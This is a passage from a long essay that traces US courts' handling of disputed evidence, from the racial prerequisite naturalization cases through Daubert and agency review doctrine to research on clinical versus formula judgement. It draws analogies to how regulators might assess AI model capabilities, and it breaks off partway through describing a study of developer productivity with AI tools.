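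Pandit won, and the government appealed. In *United States v. Sakharam Ganesh Pandit* (1926), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld his citizenship on a different ground, res judicata, the rule that parties cannot reopen a question already settled between them by a final judgment. The government had contested Pandit's whiteness at his original hearing and had not appealed, whereas in Thind's case it had sued within the time allowed for an appeal. The judges thought the original court had "erred in its conclusions" about Pandit's race, but that its judgment was still final. One of them was Rudkin, who had since joined the appeals court.

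The decision halted most of the remaining suits, but Dhillon reports that at least twenty Indians lost their citizenship after Pandit's hearing. In *United States v. Gokhale* (1928), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, rejected the defense that had saved Pandit. It reasoned that a court had no power to naturalize someone of an ineligible class, so the government could always reopen the matter. For the next six months, Indians whose citizenship the government had already contested once could keep it on the Pacific coast but not in New York. Then, at the request of the government's own lawyer, the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the judgments against Gokhale and had the suit dismissed in *Gokhale v. United States* (1928). It did not say which appeals court was right.

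Pandit and Gokhale kept their citizenship without persuading any appeals court that Indians were white. Some Muslims and Parsees tried to show that they were not the kind of Indian the justices had meant, but failed. After *Thind*, an Indian could argue that the government had already had its chance to oppose his naturalization, but he had little hope of convincing a court that the common man considered him white, because the Supreme Court had ruled otherwise.

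### Cartozian and the return of the experts

The justices had not classified Armenians, so Tatos Cartozian, an Armenian rug merchant in Portland, Oregon, could still argue about popular opinion. V. W. Tomlinson, the naturalization examiner who had opposed Thind, also opposed Cartozian. The judge was Charles Wolverton, who had ruled for Thind in 1920. The government argued that Cartozian could not qualify "if the man on the street does not recognize him as white", according to the Oregon History Project's *Tatos O. Cartozian with His Daughters*.

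Armenian Americans raised about $50,000 for the defense (more than $500,000 in 2012 money), according to one account cited in Coulson's *Persecutory Agency in the Racial Prerequisite Cases* (2012). Their lawyers presented twenty-three witnesses, including the anthropologists Franz Boas of Columbia and Roland Dixon of Harvard. According to Wolverton's opinion in *United States v. Cartozian* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 1925), both testified that Armenians belonged to the "Alpine" type found in central Europe. Boas added that nobody still doubted that Armenians had migrated early from Europe into Asia Minor.

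Science of this kind still mattered after *Thind*, although the ruling was supposed to make it irrelevant. Justice Sutherland had written in the opinion that Americans accepted immigrants of "Alpine and Mediterranean stock" as kin, using anthropologists' terms rather than ordinary language. A lawyer could therefore place Armenians among the peoples whom Sutherland's common man already accepted by showing that they were Alpine, but needed an expert to show it.

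The defense also offered direct evidence of popular belief. Dixon testified that in common speech "Caucasian" and "European" were practically synonyms. James Barton, a missionary official who had lived in the region for seven years, said he had never heard anyone suggest that Armenians were not white. Leaders of the Masons and the Loyal Order of Moose testified that their lodges, which restricted membership by race, had Armenian members.

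There were also statistics on intermarriage. M. Vartan Malcolm, an Armenian-born lawyer, had sent out questionnaires and tabulated 339 replies. Of the 257 married people, 132 (51 percent) had married non-Armenians, mostly native white Americans. Boas cited a study of about 100,000 New York marriage certificates, which put the rate of marriage outside the nationality at 9.63 percent for Armenian immigrants and 10.4 percent for first-generation immigrants generally.

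The two Armenian figures differ by a factor of five, probably because Malcolm personally knew most of the people he surveyed. Wolverton cited this in the survey's favor, but it is also a reason to doubt that his respondents were typical. The New York figure is more believable and was enough for Cartozian's purposes, because it suggested that Armenians married outside their group about as often as other immigrants did.

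Wolverton ruled for Cartozian in Portland in July 1925. He found that Armenians were of Alpine stock, that Americans commonly recognized them as white, and that they "amalgamate readily" with white people. He said he had relied only on the testimony and had done no research of his own. This was a much better procedure than Sutherland's because Wolverton treated popular belief as a fact that somebody had to prove, and the government could contest it by cross-examining the witnesses and calling others.

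But a people could produce such proof only if others already treated them as white. Lodges that excluded Indians would have no Indian members to call as witnesses. Laws against interracial marriage prevented some peoples from building the record of intermarriage that helped the Armenians. Cartozian's evidence showed that white Americans accepted Armenians, as the popular test required, but a history of exclusion would have counted just as strongly against another people.

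Legal scholars disagree about how much this evidence of acceptance mattered. John Tehranian argues that the ability to assimilate, and to behave as white Americans expected, played a critical role in the decision. Coulson replies that Ozawa had offered powerful evidence of assimilation and lost, while other applicants won with very little. He puts more weight on the defense's account of Armenians as Christians whom the Turks had persecuted, which gave them and Americans a common enemy after the First World War. Coulson is right that assimilation alone doesn't explain the results, but his explanation is harder to confirm, because Wolverton wrote about the Armenians' religion and their separation from the Turks but never mentioned the genocide.

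If an agency called a company's AI model dangerous based on popular opinion, the company could presumably respond as Cartozian did, with surveys, respected users and experts on public opinion. It would need a lot of money, and the case would be about the model's reputation instead of its abilities.

### Morrison and ancestry that does not show

Popular belief is hardest to apply to someone whose ancestry is not visible. Justice Benjamin Cardozo considered this problem in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison v. California* (1934), a criminal case about farmland. California made it a crime to conspire to put an alien ineligible for citizenship in possession of farmland. Prosecutors proved that one defendant, Doi, had farmed land under an agreement with the other, Morrison. They offered no evidence of Doi's race or birthplace, because a state statute required the defendants to prove that he was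 a citizen or could become one. The trial judge convicted both men.

Cardozo wrote that common understanding was the "governing test" of whiteness. In the same sentence, he wrote that a man was not white if half or a quarter of his ancestry was "colored", or perhaps even less. These statements are hard to reconcile, because an observer cannot see a man's ancestry. If everyone who met a man took him for white, it is unclear how common understanding excluded him, unless it meant a popular rule about ancestry, which would take family records to apply.

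Cardozo reversed the convictions. In most cases, he thought, the court could simply look at the defendant, and if that was not enough, the state could call witnesses familiar with "the characteristics of the race". Shifting the burden of proof to the defendant would mainly help the state when his ancestry did not show, and such a defendant might well not know it himself. Cardozo imagined a laborer born in Canada to parents who seemed to be of mixed Black and white descent, but who had one Filipino grandparent. Under the California statute, such a man could be convicted because he could not prove something he had no way of knowing.

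The ruling still allowed the state to leave some facts for the defendant to prove. A year earlier the justices had upheld a neighboring provision that required the defendant to prove his citizenship once the state had proved his race. Cardozo explained that a defendant usually knows where he was born, while the state may have no way to find out. He left open whether the new ruling applied in civil cases.

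His reasoning might favor the regulator in a dispute over an AI model, because a developer usually knows far more about its model than an agency does. But if nobody knows how to test the model, making the developer prove it is safe means the developer always loses. Cardozo was also protecting individuals from prison, so the comparison is limited.

### Hassan, Mohriez and the reliability of the test

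In *Wadia v. United States* (1939), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit denied naturalization to Wadia, a Parsee life insurance agent and substitute teacher, though it had admitted another Parsee, the merchant Bhicaji Balsara, in 1910. Judge Augustus Hand accepted that Parsees were Caucasian, but they had lived beside Hindus for 1,200 years, and he thought the common man could hardly tell the two apart. The record contained no historical or ethnological evidence. As a rough guide for later cases, Hand added that peoples of Europe and the Mediterranean shores were ordinarily white, and that some Asians with long ties to Europe perhaps were too.

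In *In re Ahmed Hassan* (1942), Judge Arthur Tuttle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan denied citizenship to Ahmed Hassan, an Arab from Yemen who lived in Detroit and had applied without a lawyer. Tuttle wrote that an applicant who was "clearly not white of skin" faced a strong burden of proof, but he based the decision on the broader ground that Arabs as a class were not white. It was "well known", he wrote, that they belonged to the Muslim world and that a wide gulf separated their culture from Christian Europe's. He did not expect them to intermarry with Americans or assimilate, and he took the small number of Arab immigrants as evidence of this. He distinguished *Cartozian* because Armenians were Christians who lived near Europe and had a record of intermarriage.

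Sixteen months later, in *Ex Parte Mohriez* (1944), Judge Charles Wyzanski of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts admitted Mohamed Mohriez, an Arab born in Arabia, to citizenship. He applied the same Supreme Court rulings and used Hand's guide. "As every schoolboy knows", he wrote, Arabs had lived in parts of Europe and along the Mediterranean, and had influenced European science, architecture and language. He also mentioned the philosophers Avicenna and Averroes and cited the *Oxford English Dictionary*, so his account probably went beyond what a typical schoolboy knew.

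Tuttle and Wyzanski hardly disagreed about the facts concerning Arabs. They disagreed about what the common man had in mind, which Tuttle thought was religion and distance and Wyzanski thought was the memory of medieval Spain. Neither judge heard a witness on this point, so the applicants and the government had no evidence to challenge. By 1943 the immigration service had come to regard Arabs as white, as Wyzanski did, at least if they came from outside the zone from which Congress had barred immigration.

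Coulson also lists unreported judgments and rulings by the Board of Immigration Appeals, which had to decide who was ineligible for citizenship because ineligible people could not immigrate. The following summary draws on these and the published opinions, and covers peoples whom the Supreme Court had not classified.

| People | Ruled white | Ruled not white |
|---|---|---|
| Armenians | Oregon, 1925 | |
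| Afghans | Board of Immigration Appeals, 1945 | Northern California, 1928 |
| Parsees | | Second Circuit, 1939 |
| Arabs | Board of Immigration Appeals, 1941; Massachusetts, 1944; Southern California, 1944 | Eastern Michigan, 1942; Northern New York, by 1944 |
| Tatars | Board of Immigration Appeals, 1950 | |
| Kalmyks | Board of Immigration Appeals, 1951 | |

Only Afghans and Arabs appear more than once, and the rulings on each group conflict. The five rulings on Arabs split three to two, so two picked at random would agree 40 percent of the time. Real differences between applicants could explain some of this. For example, the man in the Southern California case came from Palestine, which is on the Mediterranean, unlike Yemen. But such differences can't explain the contrast between Hassan and Mohriez, because both judges ruled on Arabs in general.

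Rulings on Indians, by contrast, became consistent. Indians had won five of the six published cases before *Thind*, but *Thind* held that no Indian was white, and every later court followed it. Judges agreed because the Supreme Court had given them the answer, just as the judges in the footbridge example agreed because they had the same handbook. When they had to decide for themselves what the common man thought, they disagreed much as they had before.

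The judges' stated reasons changed more than their consistency did. Haney Lopez counts thirteen lower-court decisions between 1909 and the Supreme Court's rulings, of which seven relied on science and six on common knowledge. After *Thind*, federal judges published six opinions classifying applicants whose people or claimed ancestry the Supreme Court had not ruled on. Cartozian and Mohriez won. The four who lost were Wadia, Hassan, an Afghan named Feroz Din, and John Mohammad Ali, a man from India who claimed Arab descent. None of the six judges relied on science alone, and only Wolverton gave it a large role.

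These numbers are too small to estimate reliability precisely. They also exaggerate the disagreement. Wyzanski remarked that he would have admitted Mohriez without a formal opinion if other judges had not ruled against Arabs. The record looks more orderly over the whole period to 1952. Haney Lopez found that applicants of mixed race and those from China, Japan, Burma, Hawaii and the Philippines always lost, those from Mexico and Armenia won, and judges wavered over Syrians, Indians and Arabs.

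Another weakness of counting rationales is that somebody has to decide what each judge relied on. Haney Lopez's case table, reprinted in *The Racial Classification Cases*, lists legal precedent as the only rationale for *Camille*, although Judge Deady also quoted an account of popular usage.

### Congress ends the test

Indians and their supporters took their case to Congress soon after *Thind*. A 1926 bill would have classified them as white, and a separate resolution would have restored citizenship to the sixty-nine men whose files had gone to the government's attorneys. William Howard Taft, who was Chief Justice when the Supreme Court ruled against Thind, wrote in favor of relief for men who were "really without a country". Both measures failed, the resolution because legislators feared a "dangerous precedent" for others who were ineligible, by which they meant the Japanese. In 1928 Emanuel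 Celler, a New York congressman who was also one of Gokhale's lawyers, introduced another bill to define Indians as white, but it also failed.

Thind became a citizen for good on March 2, 1936. According to AABANY's *Race, Color, and Citizenship*, a courtroom re-enactment by Asian American lawyers in New York, he applied under a 1935 statute that opened citizenship to alien veterans. He had enlisted in the U.S. Army in 1918. He was still not white under the law, but that no longer barred a veteran from citizenship.

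Congress then removed the barrier for one group after another. In 1940 it re-enacted the words "white persons" but added descendants of the races indigenous to the Western Hemisphere. It added the Chinese in 1943, and Filipinos and Indians in 1946. Lewis (2018) calls the 1946 measure the Luce-Celler Bill, after its sponsors. One of them was the congressman who had represented Gokhale. A list of named peoples is easier to apply than the beliefs of an imaginary common man, but hard cases remained. In 1948 the Board of Immigration Appeals decided that a man with a German mother and a Siamese father of mostly Chinese ancestry was neither white nor Chinese.

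No court overruled *Thind*. Wyzanski, who disliked the test, thought that Congress had endorsed it by re-enacting the statute in 1940, and that a district judge had to take that as his starting point. Judges could still have followed Wolverton and demanded evidence of what ordinary people believed, but Hand, Tuttle and Wyzanski all relied on their own general knowledge. In 1951 the Board of Immigration Appeals ruled that Kalmyks from Russia were white, and in 1952 Congress abolished the racial requirement.

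## 1893 to 2024: other ways the law has handled disputed science

In *Nix v. Hedden*, the Supreme Court relied on ordinary speech in a case with no racial question at stake. In the spring of 1886 four merchants named Nix imported tomatoes from the West Indies, and the customs collector at New York, Edward Hedden, charged them a 10 percent duty on vegetables. Fruit was duty-free, so the merchants sued for a refund. They lost at trial in 1889 and again in the Supreme Court in 1893.

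In *Nix v. Hedden*, the trial judge, Lacombe, set out when a court should go by ordinary speech. If a word in a tariff act had neither a special commercial sense nor a scientific meaning that differed from the common one, it was a word of common speech, and its interpretation was a question of law for the judge.

The merchants therefore had a chance to prove a trade meaning. They read dictionary definitions to the court and called two men who had sold fruit and vegetables for thirty years, but neither thought the words had a special meaning in the trade. One added that dealers used "fruit" only for the parts of plants that contain seeds. That description fits cucumbers as well as tomatoes, and it did not help the merchants.

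Justice Horace Gray conceded that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine, but wrote that people grow tomatoes in kitchen gardens and eat them with the soup, fish or meat, not as dessert. He did not need evidence for this, and he treated dictionaries only as "aids to the memory and understanding of the court".

Gray's reasoning resembles Justice Sutherland's in *Thind*, but it was sound. Botany had not failed, and nobody disputed any fact about tomatoes. Gray set the botanical answer aside because Congress was taxing provisions, and how people eat a food is a sensible guide to what sort of provision it is. Usage was also nearly uniform, and anyone could check it. A mistake would have cost the merchants a tenth of the tomatoes' value until Congress changed the tariff.

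So ordinary meaning works well when everyone knows what a thing is and a court only has to decide which statutory word covers it. *Nix* would not help if the parties to a dispute over an AI model agreed on what "help with making a biological weapon" means but disagreed about whether the model could give it.

### Keeping unreliable science out of court

A court can also refuse to hear unreliable science. Less than ten months after *Thind*, the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia did this in the case of a man named Frye, whom a jury had convicted of second-degree murder. His lawyers had offered testimony from a scientist who had given him an early lie-detector test based on systolic blood pressure. In theory, a liar's blood pressure rises as the questions approach what he is hiding, while a truthful person's starts high out of nervousness and then falls. The trial judge excluded the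 results and refused to let the scientist repeat the test in front of the jury.

In *Frye v. United States*, Van Orsdel (1923) upheld both decisions without citing any earlier cases. He wrote that a scientific principle must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this one. Frye's lawyers had argued that experts may testify whenever a question lies outside "common experience or common knowledge". Van Orsdel did not dispute this, but added that the experts' science must also be established.

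After the court excluded the test, the jurors had to decide whether to believe Frye's defense without it, presumably from their own impressions. Excluding it did not make them better at detecting lies. Excluding a disputed test can therefore leave a question to common knowledge without anyone having argued that common knowledge is accurate.

General acceptance is also a poor safeguard when a whole field is wrong. It would have helped Thind, since the leading anthropologists agreed that Indians were Caucasian. But it would have admitted racial science against the Chinese and Japanese applicants, because ethnologists mostly agreed about them too.

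The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). Two families blamed their children's limb defects on Bendectin, Merrell Dow's drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families offered eight experts, who relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the published data. Lower courts excluded their testimony because their methods were not generally accepted. The justices held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, did not require general acceptance, and that trial judges should assess whether the experts' methods were reliable.

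The rulemakers' committee notes, printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), list the factors from *Daubert*:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it

No factor is decisive. The families won the argument about *Frye*, but when the case went back to the appeals court, the court excluded their experts' testimony again. The judges complained that they had seen only the experts' "qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". The families had the burden of proof, so the company won.

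The ethnologists in the race cases could not have given an error rate, because there was no independent way to find out who was really Caucasian. AI evaluators can, at least in principle, measure theirs by comparing a test's predictions with what people manage to do when they have the model. If nobody has made that comparison, a judge applying *Daubert* would have good reason to ask why.

In 1999 the justices extended this scrutiny to experts who aren't scientists. An expert may still rely on experience alone, but must explain how it leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. The committee wrote that a judge may not just take "the expert's word for it" and should be more willing to exclude testimony as the subject becomes more subjective and controversial. One of its examples, borrowed from the justices, is a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff. A judge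 can still ask whether others in the trade would accept the tester's preparation. An engineer who works with an AI model every day might also qualify as an expert on it, but she would have to do more than say that she uses it and it doesn't seem dangerous.

Rule 702 changed again on December 1, 2023, after six years of work, according to the committee's reporter (Capra, 2024, *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*). The party offering an expert must now show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Many judges had been leaving it to the jury to decide whether the facts were sufficient and the methods reliably applied. The committee also warned forensic experts not to claim certainty for subjective methods, and told judges to get an estimate of the error rate where possible.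 The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that the judge should ensure an expert does not overstate what the method can support.

Rule 702 doesn't require a judge to decide which side of a scientific dispute is right. Experts who disagree can both testify if their methods are reliable, and the committee observed that judges rarely exclude experts. Either side can challenge the other expert's data, method or reasoning before trial, cross-examine that expert in front of the jury, and call its own expert. Winning an appeal is harder, because appeals courts overturn a trial judge's decision about an expert only for an abuse of discretion.

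Some critics did not want certain legal questions to depend on science at all. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court struck down school segregation and cited psychological research in a footnote. *What Counts As Knowledge* (Moran 2010) recounts the objection of Edmond Cahn, a professor of jurisprudence who supported the result. Cahn did not want anyone's constitutional rights to rest on "any such flimsy foundation", because later researchers might produce racist notions and "label them 'science'". He preferred legal principle to both science and popular belief. Legal principle is a good basis for deciding whether a state may segregate children, but a regulator cannot use it to determine what an AI model is able to do.

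### Common knowledge with limits

Judges still rely on common knowledge, but the rules of evidence restrict when they can. Judicial notice allows a judge to accept a fact without evidence. Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the fact must be "not subject to reasonable dispute", either because people in the court's area generally know it or because anyone can readily verify it from sources whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned. A party can ask for a hearing even after the judge has taken notice.

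Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts, which concern the parties, such as who did what and when. It leaves out legislative facts, which judges use to work out what the law is or should be, including what a statute means. Its conditions therefore do not rule out decisions like those about Arabs in the 1940s, in which Judge Tuttle thought it "well known" that Arabs were alien to Europe and Judge Wyzanski thought every schoolboy knew of their ties to it.

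The drafters' example of a legislative fact came from a 1958 case. The Supreme Court kept a rule that one spouse could not testify against the other, partly because such testimony would be "likely to destroy almost any marriage", which nobody had proved. The drafters thought judges needed the freedom to rely on unproved facts, because the facts that matter most in hard legal questions are seldom indisputable. They quoted the legal scholar Edmund Morgan, who wrote that a judge working out the law may search for data independently or not at all, and that the parties "control no part of the process".

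Under this definition, what Americans meant by "white" is a legislative fact, so Rule 201 would not have stopped Sutherland from writing what he did. The abilities of a particular company's AI model are closer to an adjudicative fact. To take judicial notice of them under the rule, a judge would have to find them beyond reasonable dispute, and the company could ask to be heard.

Under Rule 701, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Opinions and Expert Testimony* (2011), a lay witness's opinion must be rationally based on what the witness perceived, be helpful, and not rest on specialized knowledge. The committee's notes give examples. An experienced lay witness may say that a stain looked like blood, but only an expert may say that bruising around the eyes suggests a skull injury. Two heavy amphetamine users could testify that a substance was amphetamine, but a witness with no experience of the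 drug could not.

The opposing lawyer can ask such witnesses what they saw and how they knew what it was. Sutherland's common man could not be questioned this way, because he was not a particular person and had not seen Thind. Someone who had used an AI model could likewise describe the instructions it gave for growing a virus, but only an expert could say whether those instructions would work.

In most medical malpractice suits, the patient needs an expert to explain what a competent doctor would have done. State courts make an exception when the mistake is obvious to anyone. In *Hubbard v. Reed* (2001), a patient's family alleged that a dentist had pulled the wrong tooth, and the New Jersey Supreme Court let the suit go ahead without the expert affidavit that state law normally required. Jurors don't need dental training to recognize that mistake. But they can't infer negligence just because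 a difficult operation went badly, since that also happens to careful surgeons. The defendant can still call an expert to explain why an apparent blunder was reasonable.

This exception would suit some findings about AI. Inspectors who watched a model break into a test network would hardly need an expert to confirm that it could. A model's failure to break in would be much harder to interpret, because the inspectors might have given it poor instructions or too little time, and common sense is not a good guide to how much either would matter.

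*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) presents a draft amendment that would make another modest use of common knowledge. Judges could consider "common knowledge and experience" when deciding whether evidence is relevant, which is only the preliminary question of whether it has any bearing on the case.

The same committee worked on a new rule for evidence that AI systems produce. The draft would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements even when no expert testifies, so that nobody could avoid them by calling a technician who had only run the system. In May 2026, the committee did not recommend adopting the rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

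### Agencies that have to act

A judge can exclude weak evidence and let the party with the burden of proof lose. But if a health or safety agency waits for better evidence, people remain exposed to the hazard. Courts have therefore let agencies act on uncertain science, with conditions.

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation and other makers of lead additives argued that this wording required proof of actual harm. People also took in lead from food, water and paint, so it was hard to prove how much of the harm came from cars.

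The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the EPA's order by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that something can endanger people before it harms anyone. When a statute is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontiers of knowledge, he wrote, judges should not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The EPA could draw conclusions from suspected relationships, trends and imperfect data. But Wright also examined the studies in detail to see whether they could support the EPA's conclusion. The following year Congress rewrote the statute to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

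Two judges in the majority disagreed about how a court should check such a decision. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought judges lacked the training to assess the science and should focus on whether the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had told judges to review the substance too, so they had to learn enough to do it. Bazelon had a point about the judges' abilities, but an agency can follow an excellent procedure and still reach a conclusion its evidence doesn't support. Later courts have generally reviewed both procedure and substance.

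The Supreme Court was stricter in the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukemia at much higher levels, but OSHA assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe and set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage.

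The justices struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them, held that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left a significant risk. He did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions with reputable scientific support. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying clearly wouldn't be significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

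Justice Thurgood Marshall objected, for the four dissenters, that science could not yet supply such a figure for benzene and that workers would bear the risk while they waited for it. He was partly right. OSHA did make the finding Stevens wanted, using a quantitative risk assessment, and adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, but not until 1987, seven years after the ruling.

*Ethyl* and the Benzene case involved different statutes, but they are fairly easy to reconcile. The EPA had studied the lead people were absorbing and judged how dangerous it was. OSHA had applied a general assumption about carcinogens, which would have justified the same rule for almost any carcinogen at almost any exposure. An agency that restricted an AI model because "advanced AI is dangerous" would make the same mistake as OSHA.

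### Explaining a judgement on the record

Two Supreme Court decisions in June 1983 show how much an agency has to explain. Both applied the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to its licensing boards to assume that sealed, buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. Nobody could test the assumption because no permanent repository existed, but the Supreme Court upheld it without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science "must generally be at its most deferential". The Commission had earned some of this deference by discussing the uncertainty openly, using the assumption for a limited purpose and making deliberately pessimistic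 assumptions about other releases.

Eighteen days later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the justices ruled against the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which had canceled a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had learned that carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all cars and that most of these belts would be easy to detach, so it was no longer sure the requirement would save many lives.

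All nine justices found the cancellation arbitrary, because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Five also thought the agency had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. Justice Byron White accepted that the data often don't settle a question and that an agency must then use judgement. But the agency still had to examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to its choice. It could not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'" to justify its actions.

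An agency may rely on judgement when its tests are inconclusive, provided that it explains that judgement in the administrative record. It must describe the evidence, admit what it doesn't know and address the important alternatives, but it doesn't always have to commission new research. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously let the Federal Communications Commission relax its media ownership rules on sparse data, since the agency had asked the public for better data and received little.

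Someone who loses before an agency can't win in court merely by showing that experts disagree. The challenger has to show a flaw in the agency's reasoning, such as a study it ignored or a conclusion that its evidence contradicts. The agency's lawyers can't repair the flaw with new reasons, because courts judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made it. But a successful challenge often leads only to a second decision by the agency, which can reach the same result. OSHA, for example, restored its benzene limit after oil and chemical companies had successfully challenged it.

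*Thind* would probably fail this kind of review if an agency had written it, because Sutherland had no record of popular belief and passed over the alternatives. But courts don't review their own interpretations of statutes this way, and interpretation is the one part of agency decisions on which judges have recently become less deferential.

Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's view. Courts still review agencies' factual findings and policy choices deferentially. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to regulate as it finds "appropriate".

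Suppose Congress required a license for any AI model that posed a "serious risk" of helping someone make a biological weapon. Judges would decide what "serious risk" meant, perhaps from ordinary usage, as in *Nix*, unless Congress had left that to the licensing agency. They would review the agency's finding about a particular model deferentially, as in *State Farm*. In practice, these two questions would be hard to separate. If the agency decided that doubling a novice's chance of success was a serious risk, it could claim deference for a technical judgement, but the model's developer could argue that the agency was interpreting the statute and was owed no deference.

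## 1954 to 2026: studies comparing informal judgement with measurement

US courts accept an agency's judgement when the evidence doesn't settle a question, if the agency explains its reasoning, but a well-explained judgement can still be wrong. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how often this happens. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. A clinician could read the file and form an opinion, or a clerk could put the same facts into a formula based on earlier cases. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the first method clinical and the second mechanical. Meehl's book covered 16 to 20 studies comparing the two, and in all but one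 the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and reached much the same conclusion. In one of their examples, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 29 judges the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and asked which patients were neurotic and which psychotic. The judges were right 62 percent of the time on average, and the best judge was right 67 percent of the time. A rule that added three of the test's scales, subtracted two others and compared the total with a cutoff was right 70 percent of the time.

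*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behavior with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and had some of their largest advantages in predicting job turnover, suicide attempts and juvenile delinquency. They clearly beat the clinicians in 63 studies, did about equally well in 65, and clearly lost in eight. Grove and Meehl attributed those eight losses to chance and to the clinicians having had more information than the formula.

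Informal judgement therefore tends to be less accurate, though in almost half of these studies the loss was small or absent. Much of the loss occurs because clinicians, unlike formulas, don't always give the same answer to the same facts. Clinicians often reply that they can see how the facts fit together in a way that no formula could. Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, thought this ability largely illusory in experts who assess people for the courts. He argued that simple formulas can usually reproduce the experts' conclusions, and that people have trouble seeing patterns among even two or three variables. Giving them more data doesn't necessarily help.

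These studies don't show that a bad capability test is better than a good engineer's opinion. They compared two ways of using information about the same cases, and researchers could check the formulas because they knew how those cases had turned out. Nobody has records for several hundred AI models showing which ones helped somebody make a weapon. An agency could still decide in advance how to combine its test results, for example by requiring safeguards for any model that passes two of five tests. Two officials would then reach the same finding, but both might be wrong, like the judges who condemned footbridges for rust.

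### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick decisions were often excellent. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. In their joint paper, *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they describe skilled intuition as a kind of recognition. For example, a fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse because something about the fire resembles others he has seen.

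This kind of skill requires a situation with regular clues to what will happen, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Stock picking and long-range political forecasting lack such clues, but people who do them often feel confident anyway, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

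Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

Some judgements about AI meet both conditions. An engineer who asks a model for code often finds out within minutes whether it runs, and may do this hundreds of times a month. Her sense of what the model can do is probably quite good, at least until the next model replaces it. But she has probably never watched a novice try to make a virus with the model's help, and she may never learn whether her opinion about that was right. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals are often skilled in one part of their work but not another. Auditors, for example, may be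 good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

A regulator gets even less feedback. If it restricts a model and no attack follows, it can't tell whether the restriction prevented one or was unnecessary. The judges in the racial prerequisite cases had a similar problem. They learned that they had misjudged the common man's view only when a higher court reversed them, and that court hadn't surveyed ordinary people either.

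### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, tested whether experienced programmers can judge if an AI tool saves them time. The study recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

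The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

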